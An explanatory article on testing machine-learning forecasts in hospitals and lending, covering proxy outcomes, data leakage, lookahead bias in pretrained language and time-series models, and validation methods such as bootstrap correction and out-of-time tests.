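# Testing machine-learning forecasts in healthcare and finance before they influence decisions about people

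## Forecasts that inform decisions about people

A machine-learning forecast is a computer model's estimate, usually a probability, of something not yet known about a person or a quantity. Hospitals use these forecasts to decide which patients to watch, treat or discharge. Lenders use them to decide whom to refuse and what interest to charge. Testers score the forecast against the outcome, which is a recorded event such as death within 30 days or default within 12 months.

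Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, note that very few clinical prediction models are in routine use, though they cite more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. They attribute this mainly to the lack of a fair test on the right patients, but also to small samples, poor reporting and weak links to actual decisions. Lenders, by contrast, routinely use forecasts of default. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) lists three uses for them: approving loans, pricing them, and setting aside capital against losses.

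### How a model gets from records to a probability

Developers start with records of people whose outcomes are already known, called the development data. Each record pairs inputs (such as age, blood pressure or number of late payments) with what later happened, and a computer program searches for the rule that best predicts the outcome from the inputs.

The rule can be quite simple. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It was developed on data from 2,188 patients, 135 of whom died, and has eight inputs, including age, sex, low blood pressure and a previous heart attack. The model uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The weights stay fixed after the program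 sets them, so somebody enters a new patient's eight values and the model returns a probability. Newer models often use gradient-boosted trees, which are long series of small yes-or-no decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. They can capture combinations that a plain sum misses, such as a fast pulse that matters more when blood pressure is low.

Either way, the rule comes from one group of people and staff apply it to another, called the target population. The target population arrives later than the people in the development data, and often in a different place. A flexible model can also fit chance patterns in its development data that will never recur, which statisticians call overfitting. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with records of 20,207 trauma patients. They gave their models four real inputs and ten columns of random noise, then measured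 how well each model ranked the patients who died above those who survived, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With all the data, the score was 0.815. Models fitted to small samples and scored on those same samples ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The most basic requirement in the field is therefore an out-of-sample test, which uses records that the developers did not use to build the model.

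### From record to consequence

A model that passes such a test is still several steps away from doing anybody any good. Two cases show the steps.

The hospital case is eCARTv5, a score used to warn staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is likely to deteriorate. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) built it from 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals and tested it at 21 hospitals in four other states (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*). The lending case is a model that predicts default within 12 months, of the sort that banks build under the international capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2022).

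**The outcome.** Someone must first choose a recorded event to stand for what matters. For eCARTv5, that event is death on the ward, or transfer from the ward to intensive care, within 24 hours. Death is unambiguous, but a transfer is partly a decision by doctors, and Churpek and colleagues could not separate transfers that staff had expected from those they had not.

Default, too, is defined by convention. Under the BIS rules, a borrower defaults when a material debt is more than 90 days overdue, or when the bank considers full repayment unlikely unless it takes steps such as seizing collateral. For consumer loans, a national supervisor may extend the 90 days to as many as 180. Banks can also "re-age" an account by granting an extension and resetting the count of days overdue, so the rules require a written policy on who may approve this and how often. Two banks with identical borrowers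 could therefore follow the rules and still record different numbers of defaults. A model fitted at one would then look miscalibrated at the other, meaning that its probabilities would not match the observed frequencies.

eCARTv5 has 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' notes on matters such as oxygen delivery. When a reading is missing, the software carries the last one forward. It does this for only 24 hours for lactate and blood gases, partly because doctors tend to order those tests for patients who are already getting worse. The record therefore reflects the staff's suspicions as well as the patient's physiology. Gaps in the record also vary by site, and one of the three health systems in the test lacked trends in breathing rate more often than the others. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, vital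 signs and laboratory values frequently enter the record late or inconsistently.

Lenders hold long transaction histories, but *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) describes the usual practice as reducing each month or quarter to an average. This discards changes within the period, so a customer whose balance hits zero before every payday can look the same as one whose balance never moves. The choice of inputs also affects who gets credit. In *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs*, Hair, Howell and colleagues (2025) compared lenders' decisions on the same small-business applicants and found that younger owners were more likely to be approved by lenders that looked at recent cash flow in the business's bank account.

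eCARTv5 converts its predicted probability of deterioration to a score from 0 to 100, and a reader could easily mistake a 93 for a 93% risk. In the test on past admissions, only 9.0% of the readings at 93 or above came within 24 hours of a deterioration. In live use, patients with the highest scores deteriorated more often than the model predicted.

Churpek and colleagues also calculated the scores for 162,335 admissions twice, once live and once afterwards from the stored records, a comparison that few developers report. The live system produced 12% more scores, with a higher average (53 against 49), and ranked patients slightly less well. The researchers suspect that staff had later corrected some values and backdated some vital signs. The loss was small here, but the stored records on which developers test a model are cleaner than the data it will receive at the bedside.

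The usual mistake in lending is to judge a model by its share of correct predictions. If 3 borrowers in 100 default, a model that forecasts "no default" for everybody is right 97% of the time but useless. The right test also depends on how the lender will use the forecast. A lender picking the safest thousand applicants needs only a good ranking, or discrimination, but a lender setting an interest rate needs the probability itself to be about right.

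A probability affects a decision only once someone sets a decision threshold, the point at which the decision changes. With the alert threshold at 93, eCARTv5 flagged 51.8% of the readings that preceded a deterioration, and about ten in eleven of its flags were false alarms. Raising the threshold to 97 reduced false alarms to about six in seven flags, but eCARTv5 then caught only 38.6% of the readings that preceded a deterioration. The better threshold depends on how serious it is to miss a patient compared with making an unnecessary bedside check, which the test data don't measure.

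A lender's approval threshold determines which applicants get loans. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025) compared several default models and found that a machine-learning model combining credit-bureau records with cash-flow data was the most accurate. According to FinRegLab, at the cut-offs mainstream lenders use, the two best models approved about 4% more applicants than similar models built with simpler methods, while approving fewer people who later struggled to repay. These results came from simulations, and no lender had used the scores to accept or refuse applicants.

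Staff may ignore an alert, or may already know that the patient is getting worse. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) describes how a large US academic medical center displayed a commercial deterioration score, sold by the records company Epic, as colored icons on a 30-bed unit. Charge nurses were supposed to assess each flagged patient, but they acknowledged only 18.6% of the alerts. Clinicians had typically acted about six hours before the alert appeared, so a forecast can be correct and still arrive too late to be useful. In a Korean trial of a different product, staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the 2,906 flagged patients within 24 hours (Park, Kim and colleagues, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2026).

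Loan officers also override scores, and this is not necessarily a fault. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a random half of a large group of lenders a slider to adjust the machine's credit score using their own judgment. The results were consistent with discretion improving the decisions.

Churpek and colleagues acknowledge that patients benefit from an alert only if it prompts a lifesaving action and the event was preventable in the first place. In lending, a default costs the lender money but also harms the borrower, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* points out. A model that gets more people approved therefore does not help those who cannot repay. Applicants whom the lender turns away leave no repayment record, so nobody can check directly whether the refusal was right.

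### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that a model "works" may mean that its forecasts are accurate, that decisions made with it are better, or that patients, borrowers or the organization end up better off. Accuracy is the easiest to establish because it requires only records with known outcomes. To show that decisions improve, testers have to compare choices made with the forecast to those staff would make without it. To show that anyone is better off, they need to track what happens to people with and without the model, preferably assigning people to the two groups at random.

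A machine-learning model can forecast better than a simpler tool but add little to the decisions it informs. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a 2025 preprint, compares a machine-learning model with the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system based on vital signs. Both were used to forecast death within 24 hours, using data from 2.16 million admissions to fifteen Danish hospitals. The machine-learning model ranked patients better, scoring 0.932 against 0.902 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After weighing correct alerts against false ones, its advantage was at most 1.8 additional correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients. This figure is a calculation of what staff could do with the scores and does not measure what they would actually do.

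*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized experiment that tested car-loan decisions directly. Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but humans did worse on riskier and more complicated ones. This does not contradict the slider experiment, where people adjusted a machine's score rather than replacing it. The car-loan result is good evidence that the lender gained, but profits and default rates are not enough to determine whether applicants as a group did.

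The hospital evidence for the third claim is mixed. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) tested sending warnings from an already validated algorithm to a rapid response team at one US hospital. Among 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts reached the team went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts stayed hidden. That trial was small, and larger ones have since found benefits. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to see or not see a score based on how nurses document their patients, such as how often they make extra checks. Over 60,893 hospital stays, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Stays were also shorter in the units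 that saw the score.

In that trial, unanticipated transfers to intensive care rose by about 25% in the units that saw the score. Perhaps staff moved patients sooner and saved some of them. But transfer to intensive care is one of the two events in the outcome that eCARTv5 forecasts, and a hospital that measured success by counting such transfers would have judged CONCERN a failure.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, includes only one randomized trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. In that trial of 15,965 patients, doctors received a warning when a model's analysis of a patient's electrocardiogram indicated a high risk of death. Mortality within 90 days was 3.6% with the warnings and 4.3% without.

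Studies without randomization are more common and harder to interpret. Park and colleagues found that 1.06% of flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated had a cardiac arrest, against 2.07% of flagged patients whom staff did not. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert had little chance of being reassessed or treated first, which by itself would lower the arrest rate in the first group. In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared periods before and after three Korean hospitals installed the same software. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found 21% fewer arrests on the wards and 15% fewer deaths in the later period. At one of the hospitals, that period overlapped almost entirely with the national disruption to Korean healthcare in 2024, and Kim,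 Yoo and colleagues call their findings "supportive rather than confirmatory".

### Who does the testing

A model's developer is nearly always the first to test it and often has a stake in the result. Four of the nine researchers behind the Korean before-and-after study work for VUNO, the company that makes the software. The eCARTv5 paper's affiliations include AgileMD, which obtained US clearance for the product. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to want a second test by an independent validator, a team with no part in building the model. Validators usually use external validation, which tests the model on people from a different place, institution or setting. Riley and colleagues argue that each additional population in which a model performs well makes it more likely to be useful in an untested one.

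Only the hospital or lender that buys a model can test it on its own patients or customers with its own staff. The deterioration icons failed in a test of this kind, and no analysis of old records could have replaced it.

Regulators mostly examine evidence that others have produced. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared eCARTv5 based on accuracy results, and the paper reporting them states that the model's effect on patient care still needs study. Bank supervisors expect a bank to show that the borrowers in its data resemble its current ones and that its estimates remain accurate out of sample. Neither process establishes that patients or borrowers will be better off. Describing a model as "validated" is even weaker evidence of benefit. Collins and colleagues consider the term arguably misleading because people apply it to any model that has been through a validation study, including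 models that performed badly.

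## Choosing the outcome and keeping future information out of the test

Two faults can make a poor model look good in any test. First, the recorded outcome may poorly represent what the hospital or lender cares about, and a model can predict the wrong outcome very accurately. Second, the development or test data may contain information that would not be available when the forecast is made. This is called leakage, and it usually raises scores. Because neither fault produces a low score, validators need to look for both before they calculate anything.

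### Outcomes that stand in for something else

The best-known case of a badly chosen outcome is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

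The program was for people with great health needs, but insurance records have no field for need. The developer had instead trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year. Cost was a proxy, a recorded outcome used in place of the one of interest. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race.

The algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But it was a poor measure of health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, and laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this to spending. Among patients with the same number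 of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, a gap that an accurate cost forecast reproduces. They probably generated lower costs because they faced more barriers to getting care.

To measure the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the program's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also tested a more practical remedy by building three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

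| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, even though each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict and none looked defective by the usual measures. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to predict an index combining health and cost instead, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

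A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. It includes only diagnosed conditions, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate how ill they were. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients gain the most from the program, but neither cost nor illness measures how much the program helps a patient.

A recorded outcome can also be correct but have the wrong time attached. Many models for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, learn from a standard definition called Sepsis-3, which sets the time of onset from the patient's record. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centers read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A test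 that rewards a model for raising an alarm three hours before onset would therefore reward it for alerting clinicians, on average, four hours after those surveyed would have acted. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although eight written cases are a small sample and clinicians are more attentive when reading a case than when managing a full ward.

### Choosing what counts as a default, and for how long

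Lenders make the same kind of choice when they define default, usually as 90 days overdue. A 30-day threshold would give the developer more defaults to learn from, and sooner, but it would also count people who missed one payment and then caught up. A 180-day threshold would exclude more people who eventually catch up, but the developer would have fewer defaults to learn from and would wait longer for each.

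The lender must also choose an observation window, which is the period after the forecast in which a default counts. The window has to be complete for every loan in the data. Suppose 6% of loans default within 12 months, at an even pace through the year. A developer takes all loans made during the past year and treats those without a default as good. The average loan is only six months old, so about half of the eventual defaults have happened. The recorded default rate will be 3%, and a model fitted to these records will forecast about half the true risk. Leaving out loans less than 12 months old fixes this, but the newest usable loans are then always at least a year out of date.

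Even a complete 12-month window misses borrowers who default in the second year of a three-year loan. This should concern a lender that uses the forecast to set the interest rate for all three years, though it may not matter to one that wants to spot trouble early.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, call recorded default an "operational proxy" for credit risk. Default can be recorded only for loans that the lender granted. In public data from the US online lender LendingClub, 15.6% of loans made in 2013 defaulted and 23.3% of those made in 2016 did, although the researchers defined default the same way throughout. The rise could reflect changes in the economy, the lender's policies or the borrowers, and the researchers concluded that the data cannot show which. Even with a fixed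 definition, then, a recorded default may not mean the same thing from one year to the next.

### How leakage gets in

Leakage can enter at almost any stage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) sorted it into eight types. Most involve poor separation between development and test data or an input that reveals the outcome.

The crudest error is to test a model on the records used to build it. A less obvious error is to include the same person in both the development and test data. Suppose every patient has two records and a developer randomly puts two thirds of all records into the development data. For about two thirds of the test records, the same patient's other record is then in the development data, and a flexible model can score well by recognizing patients. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that was meant to predict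 gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but its development and test data contained different images of the same patients.

Preprocessing, the preparation of data before a model is fitted, can leak test information in less visible ways. Developers often fill in missing values with averages, and an average over all records carries information from the test records into the development data. They may also copy records of a rare outcome to make it more common. If they do this before splitting the data, identical records end up in both the development and test data.

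Choosing inputs using all the data, including the test records, can do more damage. Among 1,000 columns of random noise, about 50 will be associated with the outcome by chance at the conventional 5% significance level. If the developer picks those 50 using every record, the chance associations also hold in the test records, so the model appears to predict the outcome. Most associations found using only the development data would disappear in the test.

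Inputs recorded after the event, or because of it, also leak future information into the test. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. In a loan file, a field for debt-collection fees would similarly reveal a default. Future information can also leak when the test records are older than the development data, because the model has then learned from a later period than the one it is tested on.

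Kapoor and Narayanan also count unrepresentative test samples as leakage. One autism study, for example, left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. Leaving out such cases also inflates scores, although it involves no future information.

The two researchers collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields to find out how common these errors are. Together, the reviews identified 294 affected papers. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running tally last updated in May 2024, lists 648 papers in 30 fields. In one 2021 medical review in the tally, 21 of 24 papers had these errors. The tally includes only reviews that found errors, so these figures don't give the share of all studies with leakage. They probably undercount leakage within the fields reviewed, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

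Leakage can also affect which kind of model seems best. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies of civil war in which complex machine-learning models seemed to far outperform logistic regression. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better. A lender or hospital that compares a new model with its existing scorecard could be misled in the same way, because leakage often inflates a flexible model's test results more than a simple model's.

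### Forecasting what the doctor already suspects

Medical records can also reveal the outcome in a subtler way. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, measures lactate and perhaps starts antibiotics, often before the patient meets any formal definition of sepsis. A model that uses those orders as inputs can then base its prediction on the doctor's suspicion.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for the Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used sepsis models in US hospitals. It scores each patient every 20 minutes during a hospital stay. The researchers used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical center between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, then tested how well those scores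 separated the stays with sepsis from the rest. They did this for three different cut-offs. The last two columns use the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores included | Ranking (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
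| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 is of no use to a hospital because it includes scores calculated after patients already had sepsis. The middle row uses the standard test for such models, and its result is close to what a 2021 external validation found at the same hospital. But in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. When only scores from before those orders were counted, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

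Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The evidence only partly supports this. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Between the second and third cut-offs, its ranking score fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. More than half of Epic's drop may therefore reflect how hard it is to forecast sepsis early, with less data. Taking the highest score may also have contributed. Stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours, while patients with sepsis typically met the criteria 5 hours after admission, so the stays without sepsis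 had more time to produce a high score by chance.

Even so, the model was of little use as an early warning at that hospital, because a clinician gains little from an alert that is accurate only after treatment has begun. Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organizations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it improved patient outcomes. The study covers one medical center and an old version of the software. EHRIntelligence reports that Epic has since issued version 2.0, with a changed definition of sepsis.

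A live system can use an order for a blood culture as soon as the doctor enters it, so the order is not, strictly speaking, future information. But it matters whether the person receiving the alert already knows what the input reveals. A doctor already knows about a culture they ordered, but may not know that a nurse is worried about the patient. The CONCERN score depends on nurses' concern by design, and mortality was lower in the units where staff saw the score.

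### When a pretrained model's data include the answer

Developers who fit a model to their own records can check the dates of the training data. This is harder with language models and pretrained time-series models, because someone else collected the training data, often without publishing a full list. It undermines the standard historical test in economics and finance, in which the tester fits a model to data up to some date, forecasts the next period, moves the date forward and repeats. A pretrained model isn't refitted at each date, so if its training data run to 2023, a test on events in 2020 may measure memory of those events instead of forecasting ability.

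The camera company Kodak announced a large US government loan on July 28, 2020, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the jump. They asked it to say whether the price went up or down, or that it did not recall. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A test that showed the model the original headline and asked for a forecast might therefore measure its memory rather than its ability to interpret news.

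Gao and colleagues turned this into a general check. For each company and date, they added the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down", which yields a number near 1 when the model commits to a direction and near 0 when it answers "unknown". They call this number lookahead propensity, or LAP. They then fitted the equation

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP) + error

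to past results. If the model were only interpreting the headline, its forecasts should be about equally informative whether or not it recalled the date, and d should be close to zero. A positive d means that the forecasts work better where recall is stronger. For next-day stock returns, raising LAP by one standard deviation strengthened the link between forecast and return by about a third. For companies' capital spending, predicted from transcripts of calls with investors, the figure was 12%.

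The date-only answers, given without any headline, also predicted returns. This is difficult to explain without memory, even if headlines are more informative on heavily reported days. The effect also disappeared for 2024, after the model's training data ended, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because LAP fell almost to zero that year, leaving little variation to analyze.

A common workaround is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, tested this on three open-weight models from 2025: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. In one prompt, they gave a model the US interest rate, growth and inflation figures for May 2005, told it to use no knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for the interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt kept the figures and the instruction but changed the current date to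 February 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction should give the same spread of answers to both prompts.

They did this for 80 quarterly dates, drawing 100 forecasts for each version, and all three models failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps were especially noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, when hindsight is most valuable. A model might also respond to the year 2030 for some unrelated reason, so Eliseev and Seleznev repeated the test with the knowledge cutoff moved to August 2025 and mostly saw smaller differences.

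The same problem affects pretrained time-series models, which learn from large collections of numerical series and then forecast a new one without further training. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 such models and found that 94% of 401 datasets had been used to train at least one of them. They also describe how information about the test period can reach a model indirectly. A model trained on Germany's DAX share index through the covid-19 crash can reproduce the shape of that crash when asked to forecast the American S&P 500 for the same weeks, even if it was never trained on the S&P 500.

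How much this inflates scores seems to vary a lot. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared rain gauges whose records were in the training data of the Chronos model family with neighboring gauges whose records were not. After adjusting for how difficult each record was to forecast, they put the largest plausible advantage from training on a gauge's records at 5.2% of the model's error measure, or 5.7% under a more cautious calculation. When they added exact copies of records to training data, the effect became detectable in most models only after 8 to 80 repetitions. They estimate that Chronos was trained on each day of the real rain records only about once, whereas news articles repeated the Kodak story for months.

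This is reassuring about one type of data and one type of leak. Neighboring gauges recorded the same storms, so the comparison could not measure leakage by the indirect route. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on that route by Meyer and colleagues, who trained a small model with and without overlapping, correlated series. The model's error changed by about 12% on average.

The cleanest test is to forecast outcomes that have not happened yet. The 2026 paper *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* does this for economic indicators, asking language models for estimates before the official figures come out. Evidence builds up slowly this way, especially for quarterly statistics or 12-month defaults. Testers can get a quicker answer from outcomes recorded after the model's release, but they should not treat the gap between scores on older and newer outcomes as a measure of how much the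 model remembers. In the rainfall study, for example, the post-release data were easier to forecast.

Another option is to train models on text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes language models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, so any test of a model on events after its cutoff is free of this leak. The models have 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading models, so their results may not apply to the model a bank wants to use. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometrics paper, derives the conditions under which a historical test of an ordinary pretrained model is valid. These conditions depend on a guarantee about what the training data contain.

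Hospital and lender records are private, so a language model is less likely to have seen them in training. But a model asked to forecast defaults on loans made in late 2019 could still use what it learned about the pandemic, even if its training data included none of those loans.

### Checks before the first score

A validator can start by checking whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, a question included in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*. One way to check is to test the model against a second outcome it was not built to predict, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared cost scores with laboratory results. For loans, the validator can repeat the test with a different number of days overdue and a longer window to see whether the same applicants still look risky.

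Every input needs a time stamp showing when its value became available to the system, not just when the event occurred. A blood pressure reading taken at 9:00 but entered at 11:00 was not available to a forecast at 10:00. The validator fixes the moment of each forecast and deletes everything that arrived later. Agencies revise economic data, so Eliseev and Seleznev gave their models the first published figures for growth and inflation.

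Developers should split the data into development and test sets before any preprocessing and keep all of a person's records in the same set. They then calculate averages, fill gaps and choose inputs using the development data alone, and apply the results unchanged to the test data. The one legitimate exception to separating people this way is when a lender will use the model only on existing customers. A test that includes their earlier records may then reflect actual use, but it can't support a claim about new applicants. Developers should search for duplicates by comparing the values themselves, because Meyer and colleagues found the same dataset circulating under several names and, in one case, with its values divided by 1,000.

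To find suspicious inputs, the validator can test how well each one predicts the outcome on its own, then ask a clinician or loan officer how the strongest predictors get into the record. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form for documenting the argument that a model is free of leakage, though outsiders can check the answers only if they have the code and data. The validator then removes the doubtful inputs, refits the model and compares the scores. This comparison can't prove or rule out leakage, because removing a legitimate strong predictor also causes a large drop, and the drop may be small if other inputs record the same action as those removed. Deleting antibiotic orders, for example, does little good if the remaining inputs show that somebody ordered a lactate test. For a hospital alert, it is therefore also worth rescoring the model using only the forecasts made before staff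 first acted.

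## Testing on new people, places and periods

Once validators have defined the outcome and removed leakage, they decide whose records to test the model on. The easiest test uses people from the same hospital or lender and the same years as the development data. Harder tests use later years, other sites or both. Passing an easy test is weak evidence that the model would do well on a harder one, so the test has to match how the hospital or lender plans to use the model.

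Most results below use the ranking score from the previous sections, usually called the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it.

### New people from the same source

The simplest out-of-sample test is a random split. The developer sets aside perhaps 30% of people at random, builds the model on the other 70% and scores it on those set aside. A model that has overfitted will do worse on the 30% than on the 70%.

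Collins and colleagues advise against random splits in most cases, although the method is popular. In their experiments with trauma records, a data set of 200 patients left 140 for development and 60 for testing. About 15% of the patients died, so a typical test group would contain only nine deaths. The AUCs from such small tests varied widely and were too low on average, because the models had too little data to learn from. The split gave reliable answers with very large data sets, but there was then almost no overfitting to detect. A developer who dislikes the result can also split the data again until a better one turns up.

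Cross-validation wastes less data. The developer divides people into five or ten equal groups, builds a temporary model on all but one group and scores it on the group left out. The developer repeats this for each group, averages the scores and then builds the final model on everybody. Nobody has tested that final model, so the average measures how well the procedure for building it works.

Bootstrap correction estimates how much overfitting has inflated a model's score on its own development data. The developer first builds the model on everyone in the data and scores it on those same people. The developer then draws a random sample of the same size from the data, allowing repeats, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The developer builds a second model on this sample and scores it on both the sample and the original data. The difference between these two scores is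 the optimism. Collins and colleagues recommend drawing at least 500 such samples, averaging the optimism across them and subtracting that average from the original model's score. Suppose the original model has an AUC of 0.84 on its development data, and the bootstrap models average 0.86 on their own samples but 0.80 on the original data. The optimism is 0.06 and the corrected AUC is 0.78.

In the trauma experiments, bootstrap correction gave estimates closer to the true performance than random splits did. The correction works only if the developer repeats every step of building the model, including the choice of inputs, in each round. This can take too much computing for a large neural network, so a split may be the only practical option.

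All three methods test the model on people from the same source, so they can't show whether it relies on patterns that exist only there. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that identified hip fractures from X-rays. Its AUC was 0.78 on randomly held-out patients. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. The model had apparently learned a lot about how the hospital handled patients with suspected fractures. A random split could not reveal this, because the training and test data reflected the same scanners and hospital habits.

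### Later periods

A lender will use its model on future borrowers, so an out-of-time test is the natural next step. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* reports one from the Danish lender Nykredit, which employs one of the researchers. The researchers randomly divided borrowers observed between August 2017 and December 2019, using 73,152 to fit three models that predict default within 12 months, 31,352 to choose inputs and settings, and 25,285 for a first test. They then applied the models unchanged to 177,338 borrowers observed between January 2021 and December 2024.

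| Model | AUC, random split (2017–2019) | AUC, out-of-time (2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on monthly averages | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| Gradient-boosted trees on monthly averages | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Logistic regression on daily account histories | 0.900 | 0.890 |

Each model lost about 0.01 or less, and their order stayed the same. In both tests, the advantage of daily histories over monthly averages in logistic regression was too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the smaller advantage over boosted trees could have been.

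This is good evidence that the models kept ranking Nykredit's customers well for several years. However, the later sample includes no forecasts made in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Everyone in the data had also held a loan for at least 12 months, so the test doesn't show how well the models would rank new applicants.

A steady AUC can also hide serious errors in the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a model that forecasts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no clear decline. But the average forecast risk of death rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, EuroSCORE overstated the risk by a factor of 2.7, even though it still ranked patients about as well as before.

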